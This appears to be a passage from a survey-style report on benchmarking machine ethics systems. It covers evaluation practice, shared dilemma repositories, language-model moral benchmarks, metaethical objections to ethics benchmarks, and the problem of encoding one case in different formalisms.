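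This worked partly because nobody disputed the answers, since a conclusion either follows from the premises or it doesn't. People do disagree about moral cases, but questions of conformance still have definite answers. Someone who would rather call the neighbour for Ana can agree that a particular ranking favours the ambulance. A library like TPTP could therefore test conformance without settling any moral dispute. To test adequacy, it would need cases where people agree on the outcome.

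### How researchers evaluate their systems now

In the 2020 survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues, which covered 49 papers, over half of the authors gave no evaluation or only an informal one. An informal evaluation here means that the authors work through an example or say that a few results look reasonable. The remaining authors split about evenly between tests and formal proofs. The survey classifies several of the systems described earlier as follows:

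| System | Evaluation |
|---|---|
| Berreby and colleagues' framework for running many theories | example scenarios |
| Cointe and colleagues' ordered principles | example scenarios |
| Atkinson and Bench-Capon's model of Hal and Carla | reasonable-looking results |
| HERA | none |
| The unmanned aircraft | model checking |
| MedEthEx and GenEth | comparison with experts |

The three systems here that apply several ethical theories were tested only on examples. A survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues found no benchmarks, no standard tasks and few data sets in the field. Researchers also rarely published their source code, so other teams could not easily run the systems on new cases. The survey recommends separate benchmarks for each domain, with typical cases and answers that domain experts agree on.

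Zhong and colleagues found in 2025 that nearly half of the papers that start from stated principles had no evaluation at all, whereas most papers on learning systems had one. They don't count working through an example as an evaluation, and they reviewed different papers, so we can't tell from the two surveys whether practice improved between 2020 and 2025. Learning systems are evaluated more often because they need a collection of cases for training, and their designers can keep some back for testing. The designer of a logic-based system can write all its rules without collecting any cases.

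### The 2018 repository

Bjørgen, Madsen and colleagues (2018), in *Cake, death, and trolleys*, tried to start a common collection. They were mostly master's students at the University of Bergen, working with Dennis and Slavkovik, who returned to the subject in 2026. They proposed using ethical dilemmas as benchmarks, built a prototype repository and distinguished three kinds of dilemma:

- Moral philosophy dilemmas, such as the trolley problem, expose weaknesses in ethical theories.
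- Common-sense dilemmas are easy for people but not for machines. A system that has to choose between baking its user a cake and killing the user has no reason to prefer the cake until someone programs or trains it to.
- Machine ethics dilemmas arise only when the decision-maker is artificial. A lorry that takes control when its driver steers towards a crowd could prevent a terrorist attack. But hijackers could then stop the lorry by standing in front of it, and overpower the driver.

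Bjørgen and colleagues considered the philosophical dilemmas less interesting as benchmarks because they did not expect AI systems to compare ethical theories. They thought developers would either choose a theory in advance or let the system learn which options are ethical. This reasoning doesn't apply to systems that rank or weigh several theories. Many philosophical dilemmas are designed to bring theories into conflict, so they are a natural way to test whether a system applies its ranking correctly, even if nobody can say what the ranking should be. Common-sense dilemmas are better for testing adequacy because people agree on the answers.

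Each record in the repository has nine fields. Four hold the title, authors, description and a link to the source article, and the other five are labelled "logic", "feature", "actions", "case" and "duty_values". Researchers can search the collection, add dilemmas and export them in a format that programs can read.

To show how a formal version might look, Bjørgen and colleagues encoded the tunnel dilemma. A self-driving car carrying a passenger, Sarah, approaches a narrow tunnel when a child trips and falls in front of the entrance. The car can either hit the child or swerve into the tunnel wall and kill Sarah. They describe each action by eight features, based on W. D. Ross's duties, and mark a feature 1 if the action has it and 0 if it doesn't:

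| Feature | Drive straight | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Harms the owner or user | 0 | 1 |
| Harms another person | 1 | 0 |
| Harms an animal | 0 | 0 |
| Damages property | 0 | 1 |
| Allows outside factors to cause harm | 0 | 0 |
| Violates autonomy | 1 | 1 |
| Violates fidelity or truthfulness | 0 | 0 |
| Violates privacy | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a car's first priority is to avoid harming any person and its second is to avoid damaging property, and it counts the violations at each level as the aircraft does. Each action harms one person, so the car hits the child to avoid damaging the wall. A car that puts its passenger's life first would also drive straight, so testers can't use this dilemma to tell the two rankings apart. They could use a variant in which driving straight damaged property and swerving did not. Only the car that treats the two lives equally would then swerve. A useful library would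 therefore need families of related cases as well as single dilemmas.

Bjørgen and colleagues also wrote the dilemma in a notation similar to the programming language Prolog. This version leaves out the property damage, so a car that treats the two lives equally would have no basis for choosing. Its rules are also printed backwards, so one of them, read as Prolog, means that the car steers left if it hits the wall. The example is only an illustration, but it shows that someone would have to check a shared library's encodings against one another before using them to score systems.

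The repository depended on researchers adding cases, in a field that Bjørgen and colleagues recognised was small. They also needed a moderator to remove duplicates and badly described entries. Zhong and colleagues list it among several shared resources, many of which "have yet to become popular". In 2026, Dennis and colleagues described the repository's contents as a small set of examples in unstructured natural language, which nobody had assessed for usefulness or put into a form that a program could use immediately. The record format has fields for logic and features, so the main obstacle was probably the work of filling them in.

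### Eldercare cases and other sets

Ramanayake and Nallur's *A Small Set of Ethical Challenges for Eldercare Robots* (2022) covers a single domain, as Tolmeijer and colleagues had recommended. According to Dennis and colleagues, it presents structured but informal cases, each framed as a conflict between values. This framing suits systems that rank values, because a designer can see which part of the ranking a case tests. For instance, the case in which Ana refuses help tests whether the robot ranks her autonomy above her life. Systems that rank theories need more information, such as the intentions and means that double effect depends on. Someone would also have to encode the cases before any program could use them.

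Dennis, in *Evaluating Machine Ethics*, suggests five categories for a wider collection:

- choices between people, animals and property;
- basic moral competence;
- trade-offs between values;
- breaking norms or rules;
- privacy.

These categories could reveal gaps in a system's ranking. For instance, the aircraft's general policy doesn't mention privacy, which could matter if the aircraft carried a camera.

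Reinforcement learning researchers have gone further by building environments in which an agent can act. Dennis and colleagues describe one set of 15 text-based adventure games with moral annotations and another about distributing energy fairly in a smart grid. They write that, as far as they know, none of "these sets" is used outside the team that developed it. This remark ends a paragraph on reinforcement learning, so it may not apply to the 2018 repository or the eldercare cases.

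Benchmarks for language models have spread further. Zhong and colleagues report that Delphi's developers tested their model, which answers moral questions, on the ETHICS dataset, which another team had built. A later evaluation of ChatGPT used the same dataset. The short written scenarios in ETHICS probably helped the dataset spread, because anyone with a language model can test it on them.

### What a shared case has to specify

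Dennis and colleagues identify four challenges for any moral benchmark, including stating whether it evaluates judging, comparing or choosing. When a system ranks theories, a shared test case should also require it to report each theory's verdict. In the murderer-at-the-door case, scoring only the final choice would have missed double effect's questionable verdict on telling the truth.

The benchmark also has to specify how people will use the output. Dennis and colleagues distinguish a machine that acts from one that advises a person, and note that the right act for a person may be wrong for a machine in the same situation. Hal and Carla's case calls for advice, but Ana's robot has to act. A partial ranking may be enough for giving advice but not for acting. The amount of testing needed also depends on the purpose.

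A third challenge is deciding which moral qualities count, since the systems differ widely. Dennis and colleagues point out that GenEth treats a robot's readiness for its task, which affects how often it recharges, as an ethical principle, though most designers would consider this an engineering matter. Other systems include privacy or psychological well-being. If a case depends on a quality that a system doesn't represent, a wrong answer may result from that omission rather than from the system's ranking. A test could detect this by having each system list the qualities it considered before giving its choice.

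Dennis and colleagues think a machine should be able to give reasons in terms of values such as health and privacy. Knowing which options a system prefers when all of them are bad helps people decide whether it suits their setting, and helps designers spot problems in advance. This requirement favours systems that explicitly rank values, but is harder for some others to meet. Kant's categorical imperative mainly concerns whether someone is being used as a means, so it gives little guidance on weighing health against privacy. Rules of war forbid attacks on cultural sites without necessarily tracing the ban to a more general value. A benchmark that accepted only values as reasons would give systems based on such principles lower scores because of the form of their reasoning.

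Recognising the moral features of a case is a separate ability, which written cases usually don't test. A suite could therefore present some cases twice, once with those features labelled and once as raw observations. A robot that passed only the labelled version would have a problem with perception, and changing its ranking wouldn't help.

The remaining challenge is to define a correct answer. Dennis and colleagues want a benchmark to allow a range of acceptable outcomes and perhaps to assess the system's reasons. Systems that state their rankings allow a more exact method. The answer key can give a separate answer for each possible ranking. For Ana's three options and a lexicographic system, it would be:

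| Ranking | Correct choice |
|---|---|
| life ≫ privacy ≫ property | call the ambulance |
| privacy ≫ life ≫ property | call the ambulance |
| life ≫ property ≫ privacy | call the neighbour |
| property ≫ life ≫ privacy | call the neighbour |
| privacy ≫ property ≫ life | wait for the nurse |
| property ≫ privacy ≫ life | wait for the nurse |

A tester could measure any robot's conformance by checking it against the line for its own ranking. A regulator could then judge adequacy by deciding that no care robot may wait for the nurse, and so reject the last two rankings. People could dispute this judgement without disputing the robot's score.

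Each option in the table fails to protect exactly one value, so a single choice shows only which value the robot ranks last. The tester can find the rest of the ranking by removing the chosen option and asking again. If the robot first calls the ambulance, it ranks property last. If it then calls the neighbour when the ambulance is unavailable, it ranks life above privacy; if it waits, it ranks privacy above life. Two questions are enough to identify any strict ranking of these values, provided the robot compares its options lexicographically.

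Dennis and colleagues add that machine ethics has concentrated on dilemmas and neglected basic competence. Many people want to know whether a household robot would interrupt its work to stop a child falling down the stairs, or whether a healthcare system would put patients before its designers' sponsorship deals with drug companies. Cases like these have widely accepted answers, so they can test whether a system is adequate while the disputes about dilemmas continue. They are worth including even if they seem easy, because the smart home failed to evacuate its residents in a fire.

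### What language-model benchmarks offer

Researchers have built many more moral benchmarks for language models than for logic-based systems. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models and found that the number of papers was doubling about every 14 months. Three-quarters compared the models' answers with a reference standard, such as the judgements of experts or of people recruited online. Only 15% assessed whether an answer fell within a reasonable range.

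Chiu, Jiang and Choi's *DailyDilemmas* (2025) is closer to the problem of ranking values. As Dennis and colleagues describe it, it contains 1,360 everyday dilemmas generated with the language model GPT-4. Each one offers two actions and lists the people affected and the values at stake, drawn from a set of 301. Neither action counts as correct. Researchers look at which values a model favours across many choices and compare them with its developer's published principles. Chiu and colleagues found that instructions to the model had only a limited effect on its priorities.

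A language model has no written ranking to inspect, so the researchers have to infer one. This takes a lot of data because 301 values form 45,150 pairs, far more than 1,360 dilemmas could test one at a time. If a logic-based system put the same values in a strict lexicographic order, 300 cases would be enough to check that order, each setting one value against the next.

Inference would still be a useful independent check on logic-based systems. A few test choices could reveal reversed ranks, like those in the aircraft listing, or a ranking hidden in an exception.

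Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-ValueBench*, infer rankings from actions instead of written answers. Their benchmark, which appeared in May 2026, tests language-model agents on 4,335 tasks in 394 simulated environments, and each task sets two values against each other without saying so. Another language model scores how far the agent's behaviour supports each value. The researchers then estimate a strength θ for every value using the formula

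Pr(v ≻ u) = θᵥ / (θᵥ + θᵤ)

where the left side is the probability that the agent favours value v over value u. If an agent with only two values favoured life over privacy in nine conflicts out of ten, life would have nine times the strength of privacy. A lexicographic system would favour life every time, and no finite ratio fits that result. For such a system, a single reversal is more informative than an average because it indicates either an error or a condition that the stated ranking leaves out.

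The environments would be worth borrowing because each is a program with a defined state and a list of permitted operations, which is closer to what a planner needs than a prose description. Dong and colleagues also found that the same language model showed different values when it answered multiple-choice questions than when it acted as an agent. This supports the advice to separate judging from choosing. A logic-based system could show a similar difference if one module judged its options and another selected the action.

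*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a language model has learned a user's values or only features that accompany them, such as writing style. The model sees choices by a user who, for example, consistently prefers options that avoid harm and are written formally to options that promote justice and are written informally. It then has to predict whether the user would prefer avoiding harm in informal language or justice in formal language. Across nine models, predictions followed the value at an average rate of 0.30, below the 0.50 expected by chance. The models therefore tended to follow the accompanying feature, though these predictions were not necessarily wrong, because the earlier choices fitted both explanations equally well.

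The same design would suit systems that learn their rules from cases. Dyoub and colleagues' chatbot, for example, learned from only four answers to customers. A tester could look for features that always occurred together in the training cases, then write test cases that include one without the other. A system with a hand-written ranking doesn't need this test because its ranking wasn't learned from cases, but a tester could still rename the people or reorder the options and check that the choice stays the same.

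Snoswell and colleagues found that only 19% of the papers tested whether users could steer a model towards a different moral outlook. This test is easy to adapt to a system with an explicit ranking, where the tester can swap two values and check whether the right answers change. Swapping privacy and property should make Ana's robot call the neighbour instead of the ambulance. If a robot still respected her refusal after its owner moved life above autonomy, that would suggest an exception in its rules was overriding the ranking.

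Other features of these benchmarks would not transfer well to logic-based systems. Most of the cases are written in prose, so someone would have to turn them into logical facts. The answer most survey respondents support might help to assess whether a ranking is adequate for their society, but scoring against it could penalise a system that correctly applies a different ranking. Language models can change without a change of name, so Dennis and colleagues recommend recording the version, date and full settings of every test. A fixed logic program needs only a version number, but a system that continues to learn would need a record of its rules at the time of the test.

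Publishing the cases can also make scores misleading. Snoswell and colleagues warn that newer language models may have seen public benchmarks during training. Similarly, the designer of a logic-based system can write an exception for each published case and get a perfect score without improving the ranking. The maintainers of a shared suite could limit this by publishing some cases and withholding variants with different facts. This would take continuing work, and Dennis and colleagues argue that a benchmark needs permanent resources for its maintenance. The 2018 repository was a student project that relied on volunteers.

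## Whether a ranking can be marked right or wrong

Even if a robot scored perfectly for conformance, a hospital would not know whether to buy it, because the robot's ranking might be unacceptable. A benchmark needs correct answers to mark the ranking itself, but people disagree about which value or theory should prevail.

LaCroix and Luccioni's *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) argued that nobody can build a benchmark for ethics. The 2022 draft called it "incoherent" to ask how ethical a system's decisions are. The version published in 2025 calls the question "question-begging (at best) and incoherent (at worst)". The charge of question-begging, that researchers assume something they ought to defend, is milder and easier to support.

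### The argument against a benchmark for ethics

The argument draws on metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims are and whether they can be true. Its main steps are:

1. A benchmark combines a set of cases with a measure of performance. It needs a ground truth, meaning correct answers to compare with the system's answers.
2. A benchmark for ethics therefore needs answers that are in fact morally right.
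3. Such answers exist only if moral realism is true, that is, if there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinions or customs. People must also be able to find out what these facts are.
4. Philosophers dispute moral realism. Emotivists, for example, hold that "murder is wrong" expresses an attitude and is neither true nor false. Error theorists hold that all moral claims are false because there are no objective values.
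5. Researchers who claim to measure how ethical a system is therefore take a disputed claim for granted. If it is false, they are measuring something else, such as agreement with people's preferences.

These steps show that researchers need to defend their answer key, but not that a benchmark is impossible. LaCroix and Luccioni say they are not trying to disprove moral realism. If moral realism is true and people know some moral facts, a benchmark could include those facts.

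Their second argument is meant to work even then. A system may meet endlessly many rare situations, which no data set can fully cover. A chess program that meets an unfamiliar position can only lose the game, whereas a machine that makes moral decisions could do serious harm. This is a good reason not to treat a high score as a guarantee. But image recognition has the same problem, and its benchmarks can still show which of two programs makes fewer mistakes on a given set of pictures.

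The published version also answers the objection that a benchmark might have correct answers without moral facts, just as a program can learn to tell unicorns from horses and zebras although unicorns don't exist. LaCroix and Luccioni reply that the pictures of unicorns are real and that people broadly agree on what counts as one. Without moral facts, they argue, the data in a moral benchmark could record only preferences or conventions, which vary between groups. They accept that researchers could perhaps benchmark conventions, but not that the result would measure ethics. A benchmark of conventions may be enough for a hospital, which has to satisfy patients and regulators but doesn't need to settle whether moral facts exist.

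### The Moral Machine as a supposed benchmark

LaCroix and Luccioni's main example is the Moral Machine, a multilingual online game about self-driving cars in unavoidable accidents. Players see two outcomes and choose the one they find more acceptable. A scenario may set passengers against pedestrians, the young against the old, people against pets, or people of high social status against people of low status. A tester could turn the responses into a benchmark by scoring a car on how closely its choices match the average response.

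LaCroix and Luccioni object that the responses describe what people say they want, and it doesn't follow that a car ought to behave that way. If most players preferred to save people of high status, a car that did so would score well, and its manufacturer could advertise it as more ethical than its rivals. Manufacturers also have a reason to avoid some right answers, because buyers may prefer a car that always protects its passengers, even if the right act in some accidents is to sacrifice them.

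LaCroix and Luccioni acknowledge that the original study presented its data as purely descriptive. But several of the study's researchers also used the data to propose a voting system for ethical decisions, which treats majority preference as a guide to what a car should do.

LaCroix and Luccioni also criticise Bjørgen and colleagues for proposing dilemmas as benchmarks. Philosophers design dilemmas to bring out conflicts between theories and intuitions, so on this view a dilemma has no right answer. It can still have a right answer relative to a ranking. If a car's declared first priority is its passengers' lives, driving into a wall to spare pedestrians is an error. A tester could therefore reuse the Moral Machine's scenarios to check whether a system follows its declared ranking, and ignore the players' responses.

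### Asking whose values they are

LaCroix and Luccioni propose measuring how well a system matches a stated set of values, and saying whose values they are. They treat the task as delegation, in which a person hands a job to a machine. Trouble can arise if the two have different objectives or if one has information that the other lacks.

Suppose Ana ranks her autonomy above her life, while her daughter ranks Ana's life above her autonomy. If Ana falls and refuses help, a robot that calls an ambulance matches the daughter's ranking but not Ana's. A tester can report both results without taking a position on moral realism, much as value-based argumentation gives a conclusion for each audience.

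Even if everyone accepted utilitarianism, somebody would still have to decide whose utility counts. The hospital must decide whether the robot should follow Ana or her daughter, and the two test results don't help with that. If the hospital sides with Ana because adults have a right to refuse treatment, it is making the kind of moral claim that is in dispute. LaCroix and Luccioni recognise that someone has to determine which values are appropriate, and complain that AI researchers have neglected this work. Talking about values makes it clear that someone is choosing, but a tester still needs a standard for marking rankings right or wrong.

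### Scoring only the cases people agree on

A benchmark could leave out every case that people disagree about. MoralChoice, a collection of moral scenarios for testing language models, already separates clear cases from contested ones. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) used 587 low-ambiguity and 680 high-ambiguity scenarios from it, but only to test whether a model's verdict changed when the options appeared in reverse order. That test needs no correct answers, but a system can pass it by applying any ranking consistently.

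Cases with agreed answers let a tester reject some rankings, including the two that leave Ana waiting for the nurse. The tester would need cases where reasonable people may disagree, such as the ambulance against the neighbour, to choose between the other four. Similarly, *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) leaves out low-ambiguity scenarios because a clearly preferred action is trivial to justify.

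Cases with clear answers can still expose mistakes. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) cites work by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional details shifted language models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in scenarios with little ambiguity. Emotional wording can't affect a logic program once someone has encoded the facts, but it could affect a language model that does the encoding.

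LaCroix and Luccioni would object that agreement doesn't make an answer true. They also warn that a group of similar researchers will notice only the conventions familiar to them. A tester can address both concerns by asking a wide range of people and describing the score as agreement with them. Such a benchmark could set a minimum standard for rankings but not identify the best one.

### Accepting several answers and judging the reasons

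Dennis and colleagues suggest allowing a range of outcomes and perhaps assessing the reasons as well. Several evaluations of language models show how this could work. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* questions a model about its verdicts on 200 high-ambiguity dilemmas, using critical questions matched to the type of argument the model gave. The score depends on how well the model defends its verdicts, not on the verdicts themselves.

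*ContextAdapt* (2026) instead scores the action and the justification separately. An action gets 1 if it matches a professional reference, 0.5 if it partly matches and 0 if it doesn't. The justification may cite a rule from the right profession, a rule from the wrong profession, an abstract principle or a general moral intuition. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) breaks the reasoning down further, comparing how well models and the general public identify morally important features, weigh them, connect them to reasons, reach a clear conclusion and notice what further information would help.

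These methods can detect when a system gives an acceptable answer for a bad reason. For instance, one robot might call the neighbour because it ranks property above privacy, and another because it has missed the fact that the neighbour gossips. Both make the same choice, but only the second has made a factual mistake.

The marker still needs a standard for good reasons. The selfish Hal can give a valid argument for keeping his money, and the marker can fault it only by rejecting his ranking. Any score for weighting has the same problem, because two people can notice the same features and disagree about which matters more. Judging reasons therefore works well for detecting omissions, false premises and invalid steps, but it doesn't settle disputes about priorities.

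A system's stated reasons may also have little to do with its choice. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) tested 13 language models and found that they overwhelmingly used the language of mature moral reasoning, but that some models' justifications did not match the actions they chose. Logic-based systems have an advantage because the derivation that produces the verdict can also serve as the explanation. This helps only if the tester sees the derivation itself rather than a summary that another program wrote afterwards.

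### Scoring conformance alone

A tester using an answer key like the one for Ana's options can mark only whether a choice follows from the declared ranking. An error theorist, who thinks no ranking is correct, can accept the result as readily as a moral realist can. LaCroix and Luccioni's argument applies to this kind of score only if someone presents the score as a measure of how ethical the robot is. A tester could prevent that by always publishing the ranking with the score.

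Conformance is harder to mark when a system declares a whole ethical theory. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain why in a paper about language models. They separate two problems that evaluations often confuse:

- The moral value problem is to predict P(j | q, π), the distribution of judgements j that a population π would give on a question q.
- The moral norm problem is to take a question q and a theory T, and produce a judgement j with a justification r that validly derives j from T's principles and the relevant features of the case.

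A system can solve either problem without solving the other. Knowing that a model gives weight to harm, for example, isn't enough to predict what it will recommend, because a utilitarian, a Kantian and a virtue ethicist can all care about harm and recommend different acts. Kierans and colleagues criticise a benchmark that was presented as a test of how models apply principles but scored them with a framework describing which moral concerns people have.

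The norm problem is close to conformance but also requires a derivation. Kierans and colleagues argue that researchers can't yet mark answers to it reliably because they have no shared record of what each theory endorses and what counts as applying it correctly. Every team writes its own version of each theory, so a model may do well on one team's consequentialism and badly on another's. Kierans and colleagues compared nine benchmarks and found none that fully combined a shared vocabulary for norms, an assessment of the reasoning and a test of whether the system spots the morally relevant features.

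They ask for a common formal vocabulary for each theory's principles, rules and typical patterns of reasoning. Experts in several traditions, including consequentialism, deontology, virtue ethics, care ethics and contractualism, would then help build a large set of marked cases. Some cases would test whether a system recognises the relevant norms, others whether it can apply them in simple situations, and the hardest whether it can resolve conflicts between them. Testers would score the system's reasoning and its verdict separately.

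Logic-based researchers have written formal versions of ethical theories for years without avoiding this problem. For example, Berreby and colleagues' Kantian rule and HERA's give different verdicts on two of the doctor's three treatments. At least one of the two systems would fail a benchmark on "Kantian ethics", even if each followed its own rule perfectly.

### Which utilitarianism?

The utilitarian formula leaves much open, though having a formula makes the theory look easier. Suppose a care-home robot can spend the next hour either easing Ana's pain, which is worth 10 units of well-being to her, or running a game worth 3 units to each of four players, two of whom are visitors.

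| Version of utilitarianism | Ease Ana's pain | Run the game | Correct choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise well-being for everyone affected | 10 | 12 | run the game |
| Maximise well-being for residents | 10 | 6 | help Ana |
| Minimise suffering | 10 | 0 | help Ana |

A rule utilitarian might also help Ana, if a general rule of treating pain before providing entertainment does the most good. Some utilitarians would not call the residents-only version utilitarian, since the theory is usually impartial. A tester who marks the robot on "utilitarianism" therefore has to specify whose well-being counts, what well-being consists of, and whether the theory applies to acts or to rules.

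Formal properties can supply part of this specification. Three of Limarga and colleagues' properties together single out the principle of choosing the best plans, but only after someone has defined "best". The dataset that Kierans and colleagues want could list each version of utilitarianism under its own name. Experts would then have to agree only on what each version implies, not on which one is the true utilitarianism. A ranking of three named values is easier to mark than a theory, although the tester must still say what counts as protecting each value.

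### Whether people agree about rankings or about cases

If people agreed on a ranking of values, a tester could use it as a standard of adequacy even if philosophers still disagreed about moral realism. Page (2012), in *The four principles*, tested whether individuals have such rankings and use them. She asked 94 first-year psychology students in Australia to compare six principles of medical ethics in pairs, and turned each student's 15 comparisons into weights that add up to 1. The table shows the average weights and those of two students.

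| Principle | Average | Student B | Student C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonmaleficence | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Justice | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Autonomy | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Confidentiality | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| Beneficence | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Truth-telling | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

On average the students put avoiding harm first, but individuals differed widely. Many were also inconsistent. On a scale where 0 is perfectly consistent and 1 is random, the average was 0.32, well above the recommended limit of 0.10.

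The same students judged four medical cases, including a blood transfusion for the child of Jehovah's Witnesses and a patient's wish to end their life. They rated how ethical the action in each case was and whether they would do the same. None of the 24 correlations between the weights and the ethical ratings was significant, and they ranged from −0.17 to 0.12. With 94 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.2 to be significant, so the study could have missed weak links, but there was no sign of a strong one. Page suggests that the details of a case may change how much each principle matters to people.

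She also reports that Landau and Osmo found a similar pattern among Israeli social workers. Of 12 principles, protection of life was the one most often ranked first, by 45%, but the social workers agreed little on the ranking and showed no consistent pattern in how they applied it across cases. These results are a problem for any system that takes a ranking from its owner, because the system could follow the ranking perfectly and still make choices that the owner would reject.

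Page doesn't report how far the students agreed with one another on the cases, so her study can't show that people agree more about cases than about rankings. The best-known evidence for that claim is the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account, in *Equity and Principles* (1982), of his work in the 1970s with a US national commission on research involving human subjects. Its eleven members, five of them scientists, came close to agreement on almost every recommendation when they compared hard cases with easier ones. The Catholic and humanist members each cited their own tradition's principles to explain the agreement. The commission did publish three basic principles (respect for persons, beneficence and justice), but it linked each to a different part of research ethics rather than ranking them.

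Benjamin (1995), in *The Value of Consensus*, calls this overlapping consensus, meaning that people reach the same conclusion for different reasons. He also describes a hospital committee whose members still could not agree after two years on whether pregnant Jehovah's Witnesses should have the same right as other adult Witnesses to refuse life-saving transfusions. Instead of setting a policy, they described the competing principles and left the decision to the patient and clinician. Refusal of treatment was also the most contested area when ethicists judged GenEth's answers, although they agreed with the program on most questions.

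Committee decisions can make people seem to agree more than they do. Benjamin's example is a British inquiry that allowed research on human embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation. He treats this as a compromise that members could support while keeping personal views that conflicted with it. An answer key based on such decisions would record the compromise as correct. Researchers could avoid this by asking each person privately before any discussion.

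Expert judgements can also change. Bourget and Chalmers' *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. *What Philosophers Believe*, an article on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, lists some of the largest shifts among those who had also taken the 2009 survey. These include shifts towards not diverting the trolley and towards non-cognitivism, the family of views that includes emotivism. An answer key based on expert opinion would therefore need to be dated and regularly revised, for particular cases as well as for theories.

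### Findings that would favour each side

A better study would ask the same people to rank values and, separately, to judge a large set of cases, including pairs for which different rankings imply different answers. If people from many societies agreed on those cases, testers could use their judgements to mark a large part of a ranking. If they agreed only on cases where every plausible ranking gives the same answer, the first reply would provide little more than a minimum standard. If people's own rankings predicted their judgements, a system could reasonably ask its users for a ranking and rely on it. Page's results are evidence against such a link between rankings and judgements, but one sample of students is not enough to rule it out.

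To check whether conformance to a theory can be marked right or wrong, researchers could give several groups of experts the same written version of the theory and compare the answers they derive from it. Close agreement would support the dataset that Kierans and colleagues want. Persistent disagreement would show that the written version is still too vague to use for marking.

None of these findings would prove or disprove moral realism. LaCroix and Luccioni could accept near-universal agreement on thousands of cases and still call that agreement a proxy for ethics. They would then be disputing only what to call the score, and a hospital could still use the score to reject a robot that leaves patients on the floor.

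## Whether one case can be put to systems built on different formalisms

A hospital choosing between two robots would want to test both on the same case. But somebody must first write the story of Ana's fall in each program's formal language, and the two versions may include different facts. If one robot then calls for help and the other doesn't, the hospital can't tell whether the robots have different ethics or were given different situations.

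### One story, several encodings

The story of Hal, who will die unless he takes Carla's insulin, shows how much the encoding can matter, because several people have formalised it. Atkinson and Bench-Capon used value-based argumentation. Marek Sergot, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, offered a rival version at a seminar on machine ethics in 2016. As Dyoub and colleagues report, he replaced the arguments with defeasible conditional imperatives and ran them in answer set programming. An imperative of this kind is a command that applies under some condition and that another command can override. A made-up pair for Hal might be:

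```
if Hal will die without insulin, take Carla's
if Carla cannot replace her insulin, leave it
```

When both conditions hold, a priority between the commands decides which one applies. If neither has priority and each gives way to the other, the solver returns two answer sets, one where Hal takes the insulin and one where he leaves it. In Atkinson and Bench-Capon's version, an impartial Hal should leave it in this situation, because the attack goes in only one direction. A program built from imperatives could therefore avoid that verdict without changing anyone's values.

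Sergot complained that the argumentation version works badly and does not scale. Dyoub and colleagues give no measurements and don't mention whether the two versions ever recommended different actions. The complaint about scale is plausible, since a story about two people already needed 13 arguments, but it concerns the amount of computation, not ethics. Atkinson and Bench-Capon could reply that the extra arguments record why each side holds its view, which a short list of commands leaves out.

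Even one researcher using one formalism can get different answers by encoding a case differently. In his original paper on value-based argumentation, Bench-Capon first encodes the insulin story with only two values, life and property. If life ranks above property, Hal is justified in taking the insulin but should compensate Carla. A further argument excuses him if he is too poor to pay. Bench-Capon then replaces the objection about property with the objection that Hal endangers Carla's life by using up her insulin. This objection promotes the same value as Hal's own argument, so it defeats that argument even for an audience that puts life first. Although the ranking and the formalism haven't changed, Hal may now take the insulin only if he can replace it before Carla needs it. If the encoder adds that Carla doesn't need the insulin, her life is no longer in danger and the new objection fails.

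SWI-Prolog's *use insulin* is a short program based on Bench-Capon's example and written in LPS, a logic language for programs that respond to events. Each value becomes an extra goal or constraint, and the program must satisfy all of them, "without argument". The program has no ranking of values, so a tester who wanted to swap two values would have to add or remove goals instead. Its opening facts also give Carla insulin but list only a character called Dave as diabetic, so those facts alone don't imply that taking Carla's insulin puts her life at risk.

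People who have encoded the story disagree about which values it involves. Dennis and colleagues summarise it as a conflict between the risk to Hal's life and respect for Carla's property. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's model uses life and freedom instead. Taking Carla's insulin would harm neither her life nor her freedom if she could buy more and still have money left, but it would violate her property rights.

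### Formalisms that match exactly

These differences come mainly from what people chose to write down. Researchers can sometimes prove that two formalisms give the same answers from the same inputs. In *Prioritised Default Logic as Rational Argumentation*, for example, Young, Modgil and Rodrigues translate Gerhard Brewka's prioritised default logic, which applies rules with exceptions in an order of priority, into ASPIC+, a framework that builds arguments out of rules. They prove that the conclusions of the justified arguments correspond to those of the original logic. A tester could therefore put a case to both versions and treat any difference in their answers as a programming error.

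The proof covers only those two formalisms, so any other pair would need its own. *Arguments About Values* (Verheij, 2013) models value-based frameworks in DefLog, a richer logic, while keeping their central definitions, including preferred extensions. DefLog also lets people argue about which values an action promotes. This would help with the insulin story, where the encoders' choice of values could not be challenged inside the program.

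A translation also has to preserve the rule for deciding which arguments to accept. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (2018), which uses formal argumentation to represent and explain an agent's decisions, sets out several such rules. A framework can have many preferred extensions but always has exactly one grounded extension, which is the most cautious position and may be empty. In Ana's case, the grounded extension contains neither the argument for calling help nor the argument against. Given the same arguments and attacks, a robot that used preferred extensions would have two defensible options, while one that used the grounded extension would have no recommendation.

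### What each system needs as input

A case can't be translated exactly between two systems if one needs information that the other doesn't contain. Bjørgen and colleagues compared how several projects represented their dilemmas and found no consensus.

The table lists the moral inputs that the main families of systems need and considers what an encoder could take from the insulin story.

| System | Moral inputs | What the story supplies | What the encoder would have to invent |
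|---|---|---|---|
| Unmanned aircraft | principles that each plan violates, with ranks | Hal would enter without permission | whether letting himself die violates a principle, and every rank |
| HERA | causes, intentions, utilities | Hal aims to survive, and the insulin keeps him alive | the utilities, and whether Carla's loss is a means or a side effect |
| Value-based argumentation | the value behind each argument, the attacks, the audience's ranking | life is at stake | the other values, and which attacks run both ways |
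| MedEthEx and GenEth | a level for each duty or feature | Hal's need is urgent | nearly all the levels |
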